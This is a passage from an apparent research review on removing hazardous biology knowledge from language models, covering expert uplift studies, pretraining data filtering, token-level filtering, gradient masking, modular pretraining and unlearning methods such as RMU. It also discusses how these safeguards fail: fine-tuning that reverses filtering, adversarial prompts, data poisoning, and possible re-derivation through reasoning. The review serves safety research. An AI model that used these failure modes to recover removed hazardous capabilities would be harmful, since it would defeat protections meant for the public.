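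For CB-2, Anthropic relies more on experts' opinions of the model. Biology experts gave it a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None rated it equal to a world-leading specialist. They found it very reliable for reviewing literature and very strong at broad planning and logistics. Filling gaps and reviewing literature depend largely on knowledge, while planning is closer to reasoning, so the uplift seems to come from both.

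Anthropic's reasons for placing the model below CB-2 mostly concern its judgement. The model had few original ideas, chose poorly between strategies and was overconfident about technical details. If later models overcome these weaknesses, the additional uplift for experts would come mainly from the models' skill. Filtering out existing documents would do little to prevent this, because they don't contain designs for weapons that nobody has invented, though a designer would still draw on published findings.

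Facts still matter, however. Reviewers found that the model had guessed some of its numbers and presented them with too much confidence. People who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch these errors, while others kept them in their work. Removing more facts from a model would probably make it guess more often, and novices would be less able than experts to notice. Filtering may therefore hinder novices in a way that the simple model of facts multiplied by skill leaves out.

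By contrast, in an exercise with a defensive purpose, Anthropic paired five PhD-level biologists with people skilled in using language models and asked each team for a plan to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of plan apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. With a model's help, trained biologists largely made up for not being specialists. The exercise had no teams without models, so it does not show how much the model contributed.

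The CB-2 result is also harder to interpret because Anthropic has changed the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" with new weapons and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant groups without meeting the new definition. A model below CB-2 may therefore still help an expert considerably. The trials with teams of experts that METR has proposed would help to measure this, although such teams are harder to recruit than novices and success in original research is harder to define.

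### How well the evidence supports the premise

It is fairly clear that models now offer more than facts a novice could find with a search engine, but much less clear that the extra help is reasoning rather than rare knowledge. The premise that uplift comes from reasoning is most plausible for tasks in which the user already has the data and needs help analysing it, as in the computer-based part of the laboratory trial. It is least plausible where a model supplies practical details that few people know and hardly anyone has written down.

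An experiment with four versions of one model could test whether reasoning has replaced knowledge as the source of help or depends on it. Researchers would train the model with and without hazardous biology, and then train each of these versions with and without extended reasoning. They would give all four the same troubleshooting problems, first closed-book and then with the relevant text supplied. If reasoning has replaced knowledge, removing the biology would barely lower the scores of the version with extended reasoning. If reasoning depends on knowledge, removing the biology would lower that version's scores at least as much as it lowers the scores of the version without extended reasoning, and supplying the text would restore them.

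None of the studies of people described here varied the model's knowledge in this way. They compared people with and without a model, so they measured the combined value of its facts and its skill. The premise that uplift comes from reasoning is a reasonable hypothesis about future uplift, especially for experts, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify abandoning the removal of facts.

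## Experiments that filtered hazardous biology from pretraining data

In each of two experiments published in August 2025, researchers trained one language model on ordinary data and another on data from which they had removed hazardous material, then asked both the same questions. The models were otherwise nearly identical, so the filtering probably caused any difference in their scores. This design isolated the effect of a model's knowledge better than the trials with people could, but both experiments tested only what the models could recall.

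O'Brien and colleagues, who worked mainly at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, filtered out only hazardous biology and published their method in detail. The other experiment, by Anthropic, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together.

### How the Deep Ignorance filter chose documents

For examples of what their filter should remove, O'Brien and colleagues used the collection of papers that accompanies WMDP-Bio. The collection contains 24,453 papers on hazardous topics and 66,360 on general biology.

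The first stage of the filter was a blocklist. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, extracted scientific terms that rarely appear in ordinary text from 15,231 of the hazardous-topic papers. In a second pass, it checked that each term was relevant to biological risk. The researchers then dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter flagged any document that contained at least two of them. This simple text search needs very little compute, and it cleared about 92 percent of the pretraining documents without further checks.

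On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist flagged 98 percent of the documents on hazardous topics, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged were on those topics. A random sample of its terms includes the names of many viruses, but also "bioinformatics", "inactivated vaccine", two common laboratory enzymes and a standard medium for growing cells.

The second stage used a classifier to check the flagged documents and return some of them to the training data. O'Brien and colleagues trained a small language model, ModernBERT-Large, on 198,184 labelled documents. Hazardous knowledge can also appear outside scientific papers, so they had another model rewrite many of the papers as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier gave each passage a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removed the whole document if any passage scored above 0.0105. This cut-off was so low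 that the filter removed even documents the classifier rated very unlikely to be hazardous.

O'Brien and colleagues focused on two versions of the filter. The strong filter used only the blocklist and removed every document it flagged, which was 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 percent of the midtraining documents. The weak filter treated the pretraining data the same way but added the classifier at midtraining, where it removed 4.96 percent of documents. The researchers replaced those documents with others that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had not, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

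The filter added very little to the cost of training. O'Brien and colleagues estimate training compute, in basic arithmetic operations, as

*C* = 8.32 × *P* × *D*

where *P* is the number of parameters (6.86 billion) and *D* the number of training tokens (550 billion). This gives about 3.14 × 10²² operations. The most expensive version of the filter, which used the classifier at both stages, needed 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83 percent as much. The weak filter needed 0.61 percent. The percentage should fall for larger models, because the work of filtering depends on the amount of text and the work of training depends on the size of the model as well. If a model ten times larger used the same text, the same filter would cost less than 0.1 percent of its training compute.

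The loss of good text may be a larger drawback. The strong filter discarded about 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million pretraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model using a much more selective filter, which removed only the 0.94 percent of documents that the classifier scored above 0.5. If the classifier's scores are roughly accurate probabilities, only about one in nine of the documents the strong filter discarded was more likely than not to be on a hazardous topic.

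O'Brien and colleagues published random examples of what the weak filter removed from the midtraining data, and some are obvious mistakes, such as a news report on oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic, an encyclopedia entry on a cancelled basketball tournament and a question about protecting software from reverse engineering. They acknowledge that the filter probably has a high false positive rate and expect that better engineering could reduce it.

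### Shortcuts in multiple-choice tests

A model can answer many WMDP-Bio questions correctly without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. Correct answers tend to be longer, probably because the question writers added qualifications to make them precise.

O'Brien and colleagues also gave three larger models the answer options without the questions, and the models still chose correctly 50 to 55 percent of the time. All three were right on the same 405 questions, nearly a third of the test. The researchers removed these to make a corrected version with 868 questions, which they call Robust MCQA.

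This correction is only partial. Without seeing the questions, Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option for 54.67 percent of the original 1,273, or about 696. Removing the 405 questions that all three models got right leaves it with 291 correct answers out of 868, or 33.5 percent. The same calculation gives 28.7 and 26.8 percent for the other two models. A score of 34 percent on the corrected test may therefore reflect less biological knowledge than a comparison with the 25 percent expected from random guessing would suggest.

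The second corrected version, Verified Cloze, never shows the model the options together. The model receives the question, and the researchers calculate how probable it finds each of the four answers as a continuation. For an answer made of *n* tokens, the score is

(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(token *i* | question and earlier tokens)

Dividing by *n* stops short answers from having an automatic advantage. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. This version has 1,076 questions because it leaves out the 197 originals that make sense only when the options appear together, such as those with an "all of the above" option.

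Cloze scoring prevents the model from comparing the options, but it also lowers the scores of models that know a lot. Llama 3.1 8B, a much better trained model of similar size, scored 72.4 percent on the full WMDP-Bio and 46.3 percent on the cloze version. A model that scores near chance on the cloze version may therefore still have some knowledge that it could use in another format.

### What the filtered models still knew

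O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data weighted towards science and question answering. They repeated a little of the text left after filtering so that the filtered models trained on as many tokens as the others. A computing contract worth $476,000 covered all of the pretraining runs.

| Test (percent correct) | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
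|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, all questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| WMDP-Bio, Robust MCQA | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, Verified Cloze | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (the last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

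On the full test, the strong filter removed 46 percent of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing (12.9 of 27.8 points). On Robust MCQA, the strong filter removed 42 percent and the weak filter removed 50 percent. On the cloze version, both filtered models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, so filtering had removed nearly all of the measurable knowledge.

The two filters did about equally well. With 868 questions, the sampling error on each Robust MCQA score is about 1.6 percentage points, so the 1.4-point gap between the filters means little. The 7.6-point gap between the unfiltered model and the strongly filtered one is too large to be explained by sampling error.

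O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the filtered model scored lower only because the filter had removed examples of biology quizzes, leaving the model less used to the format. They trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on almost 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents, from which they had first removed hazardous biology. Both improved by about two points on Robust MCQA and the gap between them stayed the same, which is good evidence that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

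O'Brien and colleagues also added false documents about biological threats to the midtraining data, hoping that the model would learn wrong answers. Some documents contained subtle errors and others were close to nonsense. Training on them often raised the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the test. If so, a score can rise without the model learning any true facts, and a small change in the score is weak evidence about knowledge.

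O'Brien and colleagues also compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that disrupts a trained model's internal processing of hazardous text. Circuit breaking lowered multiple-choice scores slightly more, while filtering lowered cloze scores slightly more. Circuit breaking also held up better when the prompt included 16 questions with their answers, and filtering held up better against a prompt prefix that a program had optimised to draw out correct answers. These closed-book tests give little reason to prefer either method. The case for filtering depends more on its resistance to fine-tuning, which they tested with up to 300 million tokens of hazardous-topic text.

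General abilities changed little. The average score on the four general tests was 56.1 percent for the unfiltered model, 55.5 with the strong filter and 57.9 with the weak one. The strong filter lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points, and MMLU includes virology and other biology questions. The weak filter seems to have raised the LAMBADA score by seven points, but the unfiltered model's score is listed as 51.9 elsewhere in the paper, so much of this improvement is probably noise.

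### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, began by comparing six ways for a program to recognise hazardous documents:

- A small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- A large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that received written rules about what counts as harmful.
- A comparison between an ordinary model and one fine-tuned on harmful text. A document is suspicious if the second model predicts its words much better than the first.
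- The same comparison, except that the second model has harmful documents in its prompt instead of in its training.
- FastText, a very cheap classifier that looks at pairs of neighbouring words.
- A search for names from a list of hazardous items.

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they generated some. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary science questions from MMLU to produce harmless documents, and had a version trained without refusals answer WMDP questions to produce harmful ones. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents that a classifier flags with the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and has a maximum of 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written rules scored highest, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model scored 0.94. They excluded the name search because it was designed to catch only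 some kinds of harm.

Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over the whole pretraining dataset would have cost too much, so Chen and colleagues built three filters around the small model and pretrained models on the filtered data. One filter used the small model alone, one added the name search, and one added Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a two-step process. Adding the name search brought no consistent benefit. The filter with Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly increased the pretrained model's score on hazardous questions, even though Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been the best classifier in the earlier comparison. Chen and colleagues suggest that real web documents differed too much from the generated ones. A classifier's accuracy on test documents was a poor predictor of what the language model would learn, so developers who report only their filters' accuracy leave out the more important measurement, which is how the pretrained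 model scores on hazardous questions.

The small model alone worked best. It reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, each with a margin of 0.4 points. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33 percent relative to chance. They first calculate how much of the advantage over random guessing remains:

(30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filter removed about 33 percent of the advantage over chance. Subtracting chance is reasonable, but it turns a fall of 2.9 points into a large percentage and makes the result sensitive to small errors. If each score were off by up to 0.4 points, the reduction could be anywhere from 25 to 41 percent.

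The unfiltered model also had little hazardous knowledge to lose. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four options. If it knows a fraction *k* of the answers, its accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*)/4, so

*k* = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

By this formula, the unfiltered model had learned 11.6 percent of the answers and the filtered model 7.7 percent. In the experiment by O'Brien and colleagues, the unfiltered model had learned 24 percent of the answers on Robust MCQA, and the strong filter reduced this to 14 percent. Neither unfiltered model would have been a very useful source of hazardous facts.

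It is unclear what a one-third reduction would mean for a more knowledgeable model. If a filter removed a third of Llama 3.1 8B's advantage over guessing on WMDP-Bio, its score would fall from 72.4 to about 56.6 percent, which is still higher than the score of the unfiltered model that O'Brien and colleagues trained. The risk depends on how much knowledge remains, so a percentage reduction is not enough to judge a filter by.

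Chen and colleagues found no significant loss on MMLU, prose or code at their chosen filter setting, though the mathematics results were noisy. When they made the filter more aggressive, performance fell mainly in ordinary chemistry and biology. This is what one would expect if hazardous and harmless science overlap, and it limits how much more aggressive a developer could make this kind of filter.

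### Filters fitted to the test

Both experiments tested their filters under favourable conditions. O'Brien and colleagues built their blocklist and trained their classifier on a collection that includes the source papers for the WMDP-Bio questions. Chen and colleagues evaluated their classifiers on documents generated from WMDP questions, then also used WMDP questions to test the pretrained models.

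This is a sensible way to test whether filtering can work at all. But a developer trying to remove truly dangerous knowledge would first have to define it without a published list of questions to aim at, and would probably miss some topics. The measured reductions are therefore best read as what a filter can achieve when its target is known in advance. A well-funded developer might do better on the same target, though, because the O'Brien filter was crude and both experiments tuned their filters only lightly.

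### Precise knowledge and general propensities

Filtering had a mixed record before these experiments. Maini and colleagues, and later a second group, trained models on data without toxic or otherwise harmful text, then taught them to refuse harmful requests. These models sometimes resisted malicious prompts less well than models that had seen the harmful text. Both groups suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it.

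O'Brien and colleagues ran their own tests on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one filtered and one unfiltered. They attacked both models in several ways, and GPT-4o graded whether and how well the models complied with 250 harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was considerably more vulnerable to prompts that contained examples of harmful requests with compliant answers.

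O'Brien and colleagues attribute the difference from the biology results to their distinction between precise facts and general tendencies, which they call propensities. A model that has never seen toxic text can still produce it after a few examples, but if a filter removes the few documents that state a fact, the model has little else to learn it from.

The hypothesis is plausible and fits a smaller experiment. Lee and colleagues had similar success suppressing unwanted abilities in models of up to 500 million parameters by training them on selected data. However, O'Brien and colleagues proposed the hypothesis after seeing the results, and the experiments it reconciles used different models, filters and measures of success. A stronger test would apply the same filtering method to a body of facts and to a propensity in the same model.

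Troubleshooting fits neither category well because it combines precise facts with general methods of diagnosis. If the hypothesis is right, filtering should weaken a model's performance on the parts that depend on a few specialised documents, but have little effect on its general ability to compare possible causes, propose a check and interpret the result.

### What the preserved biology leaves open

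Both groups count it as a success when a filtered model keeps its knowledge of ordinary biology. This is reasonable because students, doctors and researchers need that knowledge, but it also helps in troubleshooting experiments, whether they are for a vaccine or a weapon.

None of the tests required a model to diagnose a failed experiment, so a filter that badly damaged troubleshooting ability could have produced the same scores as one that left it intact. The mathematics and code tests that Chen and colleagues added are also quite different from that task.

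The filter removed some ordinary laboratory troubleshooting. The removed documents that O'Brien and colleagues list include a question-and-answer exchange about why a method for sequencing single cells sometimes treats two cells as one, which has no obvious connection to weapons. Because the blocklist contained common enzymes and growth media, it probably removed many other practical discussions like this. The filter could therefore have weakened troubleshooting more than textbook biology, and the loss would barely have shown on the general benchmarks.

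A limited search found no published experiment that compared filtered and unfiltered versions of a language model on laboratory troubleshooting, or after both had reasoning training. The closest result comes from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), which studies models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The paper tests them on predictions, such as the effect of a mutation, which require more than recalling stored facts. It reports that fine-tuning can reverse the filtering at relatively low cost. But predicting a protein's properties has little in common with advising a person on a failed experiment, so the result is only weak evidence about troubleshooting.

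O'Brien and colleagues have released their models, so anyone could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the same reasoning training and compare them. However, the models are probably too weak for the comparison to be very informative. They have had no formal training in following instructions, they cannot process images, and even the unfiltered one has much less biology knowledge than other open models of its size. If both versions failed nearly every troubleshooting question, researchers could not tell what effect the filter had.

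A larger pair of models need not be prohibitively expensive, because the openly documented Olmo 3 family already includes a reasoning model that could serve as the unfiltered one. Researchers would only have to train a filtered version, which would cost about $2.75 million at 32 billion parameters, plus the cost of the filter and the troubleshooting tests.

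## Finer filtering and the effect of model size

If a capable model can work out what a filter removed, filtering should become less effective as models grow. O'Brien and colleagues compared filters at only one model size, so they could not test this prediction. Later experiments tested it, and the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with model size up to 5 billion parameters.

### Removing medicine token by token

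The most detailed results come from *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford, who trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small contain too little knowledge about weapons for tests to show whether a filter has worked, so Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the forget domain and biology as a closely related retain domain. Their definition of medicine includes diagnosis, treatment, human physiology and virology, but excludes non-medical genetics and biochemistry. A biosecurity filter should likewise remove an applied field and keep the underlying science.

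Filtering whole documents turned out to be imprecise. A document classifier flagged 18 percent of the educational web pages in the training data, but only about half of the tokens in the flagged pages were medical. A document filter also misses some medical text, because medical passages were scattered through the rest of the data. Only about 23 percent of all documents contained no medical tokens.

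A token filter classifies each token in context, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computing. Rathi and Radford tried two versions. In loss masking, the model still receives the medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. In token removal, a placeholder also replaces each medical token in the input. Removal leaves gaps in sentences, but it suppressed medical knowledge more than loss masking did.

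Labelling individual tokens by hand would be very slow, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable subjects. They selected 600 medical features in Gemma 2, an open-weight model from Google. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. They then used these labels to train a classifier that takes much less compute to run, and applied it to the whole dataset. The classifier's labels differed from the original ones about 11 percent of the time.

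To compare the two kinds of filter, they trained 521-million-parameter models on data with 3 to 50 percent of the tokens removed. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less.

### Compute slowdown

Rathi and Radford express the strength of a filter as a compute slowdown. They first measure a filtered model's loss on medical text, which is a score for how badly it predicts the next token. They then estimate how much compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The slowdown is

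*S* = *C_f* / *C_b*

where *C_f* is the compute used to train the filtered model and *C_b* is the compute that the unfiltered one would need. Suppose that a filtered model trained with 1,000 units of compute predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 10 units. The slowdown is then 100.

For the 1.8-billion-parameter models, the slowdown was about 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. In this experiment, training text grew in proportion to the number of parameters, so compute grew with the square of model size. A slowdown of 30 therefore means that the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model √30 times smaller, with about 330 million parameters. For token removal, the equivalent unfiltered model would have about 22 million parameters.

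The smallest unfiltered model in the series had 61 million parameters, and the series covers only about a 900-fold range of compute. The figure of 7,000 therefore seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the models that Rathi and Radford trained. The figure of 30 is more reliable because it falls within that range.

Slowdowns also look dramatic because loss falls slowly as compute rises. Loss usually follows a power law, proportional to *C*^(−*α*), where *C* is compute and *α* is a small exponent. If *α* were 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 56 percent higher than the unfiltered model's (7,000^0.05 ≈ 1.56), and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 19 percent higher. These differences are substantial, but a slowdown of 7,000 does not mean that the filtered model has one seven-thousandth of the unfiltered model's knowledge.

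Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew. The loss of the filtered models on medical text still fell with more compute, but with a smaller exponent, *β*. Setting the two power laws equal gives a slowdown that grows in proportion to

*C*^(1 − *β*/*α*)

If *β* were half of *α*, a hundredfold increase in compute would raise the slowdown tenfold. The filtered model would still improve, since it would match an unfiltered model trained with ten times as much compute as the one it matched before. A larger filtered model therefore still predicts medical text better than a smaller one, but filtering takes away a larger share of the benefit of scale.

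### Exams and written answers

Loss is a somewhat unfair test of loss masking, which acts directly on the prediction of medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on exam questions. The filtered models scored around chance on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, and on MedQA-USMLE, which has clinical questions in the style of the American licensing exam. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other sciences or on non-scientific subjects.

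The clinical questions are relevant because diagnosing a patient is somewhat like diagnosing a failed experiment. Removing the field's text seems to have removed the model's ability to apply the field's facts, as well as its knowledge of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because even an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion parameters is poor at diagnosis.

The models gave open-ended answers to health questions that people commonly type into search engines, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged the answers. According to the paper's main text, token filtering made answers ten times less likely to be correct and four times less likely to be relevant or coherent, but a figure caption gives up to twenty times and three times. Document filtering had a milder effect.

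The mistakes show how a model fills a gap in its knowledge. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, all three filtered models wrote about low temperatures, apparently because that meaning of "cold" was still common in their training data. This was a kind of derivation from the remaining data, and it produced a fluent but wrong answer. A larger model might infer that the question was about an illness, but it would still need information about the symptoms.

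Filtering did not necessarily make the models harder to control. Barez and colleagues had warned that a model without hazardous knowledge may fail to recognise a hazard. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, then tested them on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

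This is probably because unfamiliar text is easy to recognise as unfamiliar. In a separate test on small models, the internal activity of token-filtered models poorly predicted whether a text concerned neurology or infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse questions about a whole field, but would struggle to teach it to answer vaccine questions and refuse weapons questions if the filter had removed text on both topics.

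These exams and written tests do not show a trend with model size. Rathi and Radford found that even unfiltered models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak to give useful results, so the evidence that filtering works better in larger models comes only from prediction loss.

### When the labels are wrong

When Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels, even a slight increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can partly compensate by removing anything that looks even remotely medical, if the model is large enough to learn the retained subjects from what is left. This worked in their experiments, although the most aggressive filters reduced performance in all areas. Filtering was also about ten times less effective when it started 40 percent of the way through training.

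Filtering mistakes may matter more in larger models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants malicious text in the training data. In that research, the number of planted samples needed to change a model's behaviour stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of hazardous facts, a larger model will need a more accurate filter to get the same protection.

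Their alternative, Selective Gradient Masking, keeps the hazardous text in the training data but confines what the model learns from it to a part of the network that the developer can delete. Before training, the developer reserves a small share of the parameters for the forget domain. Training then treats three kinds of text differently:

- Text labelled as belonging to the forget domain updates only the reserved parameters.
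- Text confidently labelled as safe passes through the network with the reserved parameters switched off, so the model learns to manage without them.
- Text with no confident label updates the whole network in the ordinary way.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. The method tolerates missing labels because, once labelled examples have made the reserved parameters specialise in a subject, unlabelled text on that subject mostly updates those parameters too. This effect is called absorption. Shilov and colleagues checked it by measuring how strongly each kind of text changed each group of parameters.

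They first tested the method on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget domain. In one run they left 20 percent of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so about 0.7 percent of the unlabelled Spanish had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

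Separating Spanish from English is probably much easier than separating hazardous biology from ordinary biology, because the two languages share few words. In a more realistic experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained 254-million-parameter models on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 percent of the text. They compared their method with a weak filter that removed only biology articles and a strict one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

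| Compute penalty (percent) | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

The negative numbers arise because the filtered models trained on extra general text in place of the removed articles. A 95 percent penalty is a 20-fold slowdown and a 99 percent penalty is a 100-fold slowdown, so the advantage in the first column looks small when measured as a penalty but fivefold when measured as a slowdown.

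Selective Gradient Masking harmed performance on neighbouring subjects much more than the weak filter did. Shilov and colleagues prefer to compare the methods at equal loss on the retained subjects, and by that measure theirs removed more biology than either filter. But a developer with a fixed budget who cares about medicine could reasonably choose the weak filter. Selective Gradient Masking is more attractive if the labels are poor, or if the only other way to catch stray biology is to discard several whole subjects.

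### The trend up to 5 billion parameters

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the comparison to larger models. It used a method from the same family, which adds a small removable module to each layer of the network for each dual-use subject. This appears to be the technique behind the "off switch" that Anthropic has described, so the two accounts should count as one piece of evidence.

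The training data was mostly web text and code. About 1 percent of it was specialised material on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised code. Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and compared their method with ordinary data filtering at each size.

As model size increased, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on the retained subjects. The modular method gave similar results to filtering at nearly every size, apart from an unexpectedly high score on a retained subject at 5 billion parameters, which Roland and colleagues attribute to their training settings. They could do only one run at each of the two largest sizes, so the trend is less certain there.

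The size comparison removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp from every model but left all biology, including virology, in place. The pattern Rathi and Radford found in medicine also appeared in these quite different subjects, which makes it more likely to hold for hazardous biology, but nobody has directly measured whether it does.

Labels mattered here too. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data for 400-million-parameter models, the filtered model predicted the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model that had completed 85 percent of its training, or 60 percent with the modular method. These correspond to slowdowns of only about 1.2 and 1.7, so a filter that misses half of its target achieves very little. The slowdowns are not directly comparable with the slowdown of 7,000, because they were measured along the training run of a single model rather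 than across models of different sizes.

Roland and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the trend. A small model improves on specialised text mainly by learning ordinary language, which filtering does not remove. A larger model has already learned the language, so more of its improvement comes from knowledge of the subject, which a filtered model cannot get. If this is right, the gap widens mostly because the unfiltered model improves more.

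### What the trend implies for re-derivation

These results are evidence against the idea that models can easily infer what a filter removed. A model that could infer most of medicine from biology and general science would predict medical text nearly as well as a model trained on such text. Yet the slowdown grew with model size in two sets of experiments on different subjects. That it grows is fairly well supported, though how much is uncertain.

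However, the largest models in these experiments are still small. The 5-billion-parameter model was trained on about 100 billion tokens, while Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion. Rathi and Radford suggest that the trend could be U-shaped, with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and less effective beyond it. A very capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few samples that the filter misses, or from a few examples that a search tool supplies.

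Suppose that 0.1 percent of the training text is hazardous and that a filter misses 1 percent of that hazardous text. The filter would let through 360,000 hazardous tokens for a 1.8-billion-parameter model trained on about 36 billion tokens, and 59 million for a model trained on 5.9 trillion. In the experiments so far, filtering became more effective as models grew, even though the amount of missed text also increased, by about thirtyfold between the smallest and largest models that Rathi and Radford trained. That trend could still reverse at a size that nobody has tested.

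Prediction loss also measures a model without letting it reason first, so the model might still derive, through a long chain of steps, a fact that it cannot produce at once. None of the models in these experiments were trained in extended reasoning, and Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether later training would reinforce or erode the separation between subjects. In the medical study m1, longer reasoning did not correct wrong medical knowledge, which gives some reason to doubt that reasoning would make up for missing knowledge. However, the models in m1 had been trained on medical text in the ordinary way.

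Even if a reasoning model could rebuild the knowledge removed by filtering, it would probably have to write a lot about the forbidden subject to do so. Rathi and Radford argue that this would give a monitoring classifier much more text to inspect, making the request harder to disguise. Filtering could therefore remain useful, though only for closed models.

A direct test would measure how the performance gap between filtered and unfiltered reasoning models of several sizes changes as researchers let them write more reasoning steps. If re-derivation is as serious a threat as critics expect, extra steps should close the gap, and do so faster in larger models.

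## Unlearning experiments on ordinary and reasoning models

Once a model is trained, its developer cannot filter the data without retraining from scratch, so unlearning is the main way left to remove knowledge. Much of the research on unlearning hazardous subjects uses one of two related methods. Both change the model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of the network calculates from a text and passes to the next layer. This disrupts how the model processes a subject, but neither method looks for where the network stores a fact. Later experiments tested whether the disruption also removes the knowledge.

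### RMU

Li and colleagues developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) alongside the WMDP benchmark. RMU fine-tunes a trained model on a forget set of hazardous text and a retain set of ordinary text. For biology, the forget set consisted of papers used to write the WMDP-Bio questions, but not the questions themselves.

Before training, the developer picks a random direction, *u*, and keeps it fixed. Training then repeats three steps:

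1. Run hazardous text through the model and measure how far the activations at one chosen layer are from *c* × *u*, where *c* is a large number.
2. Run ordinary text through the model and through a frozen copy of the original, and measure how far apart the two sets of activations are.
3. Adjust the weights to reduce both distances.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, write the two distances as

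forget loss = average of ‖*M*(*x_f*) − *c* × *u*‖²

retain loss = average of ‖*M*(*x_r*) − *M₀*(*x_r*)‖²

where *x_f* and *x_r* are hazardous and ordinary texts, *M* gives the activations of the model in training and *M₀* those of the original. The method minimises the forget loss plus *γ* times the retain loss, and a larger *γ* protects ordinary abilities more. After training, the later layers receive nearly the same meaningless signal for every hazardous text, which gives them little to build an answer from.

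The first version of the method, called CUT, instead pushed the model's activations in the direction of a novice's. Li and colleagues found this direction by comparing the activations for a prompt such as "You are a novice at bioterrorism" with those for the same prompt about an expert. CUT lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-Bio score from 65.5 to 29.3 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, while its MMLU score fell only from 58.5 to 57.0. The larger Yi-34B's scores fell from 76.3 to 30.9 on WMDP-Bio and from 72.9 to 69.0 on MMLU.

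These averages don't show that the treated Zephyr model lost much of its introductory virology, a neighbouring subject, while keeping its college biology. Li and colleagues had used Wikipedia text as the retain set, which gave the method little information for separating hazardous biology from harmless biology. They had also collected general biology papers to use as retain text, but the method worked better when the retain text was unlike the forget text, because training on similar text restored the removed knowledge.

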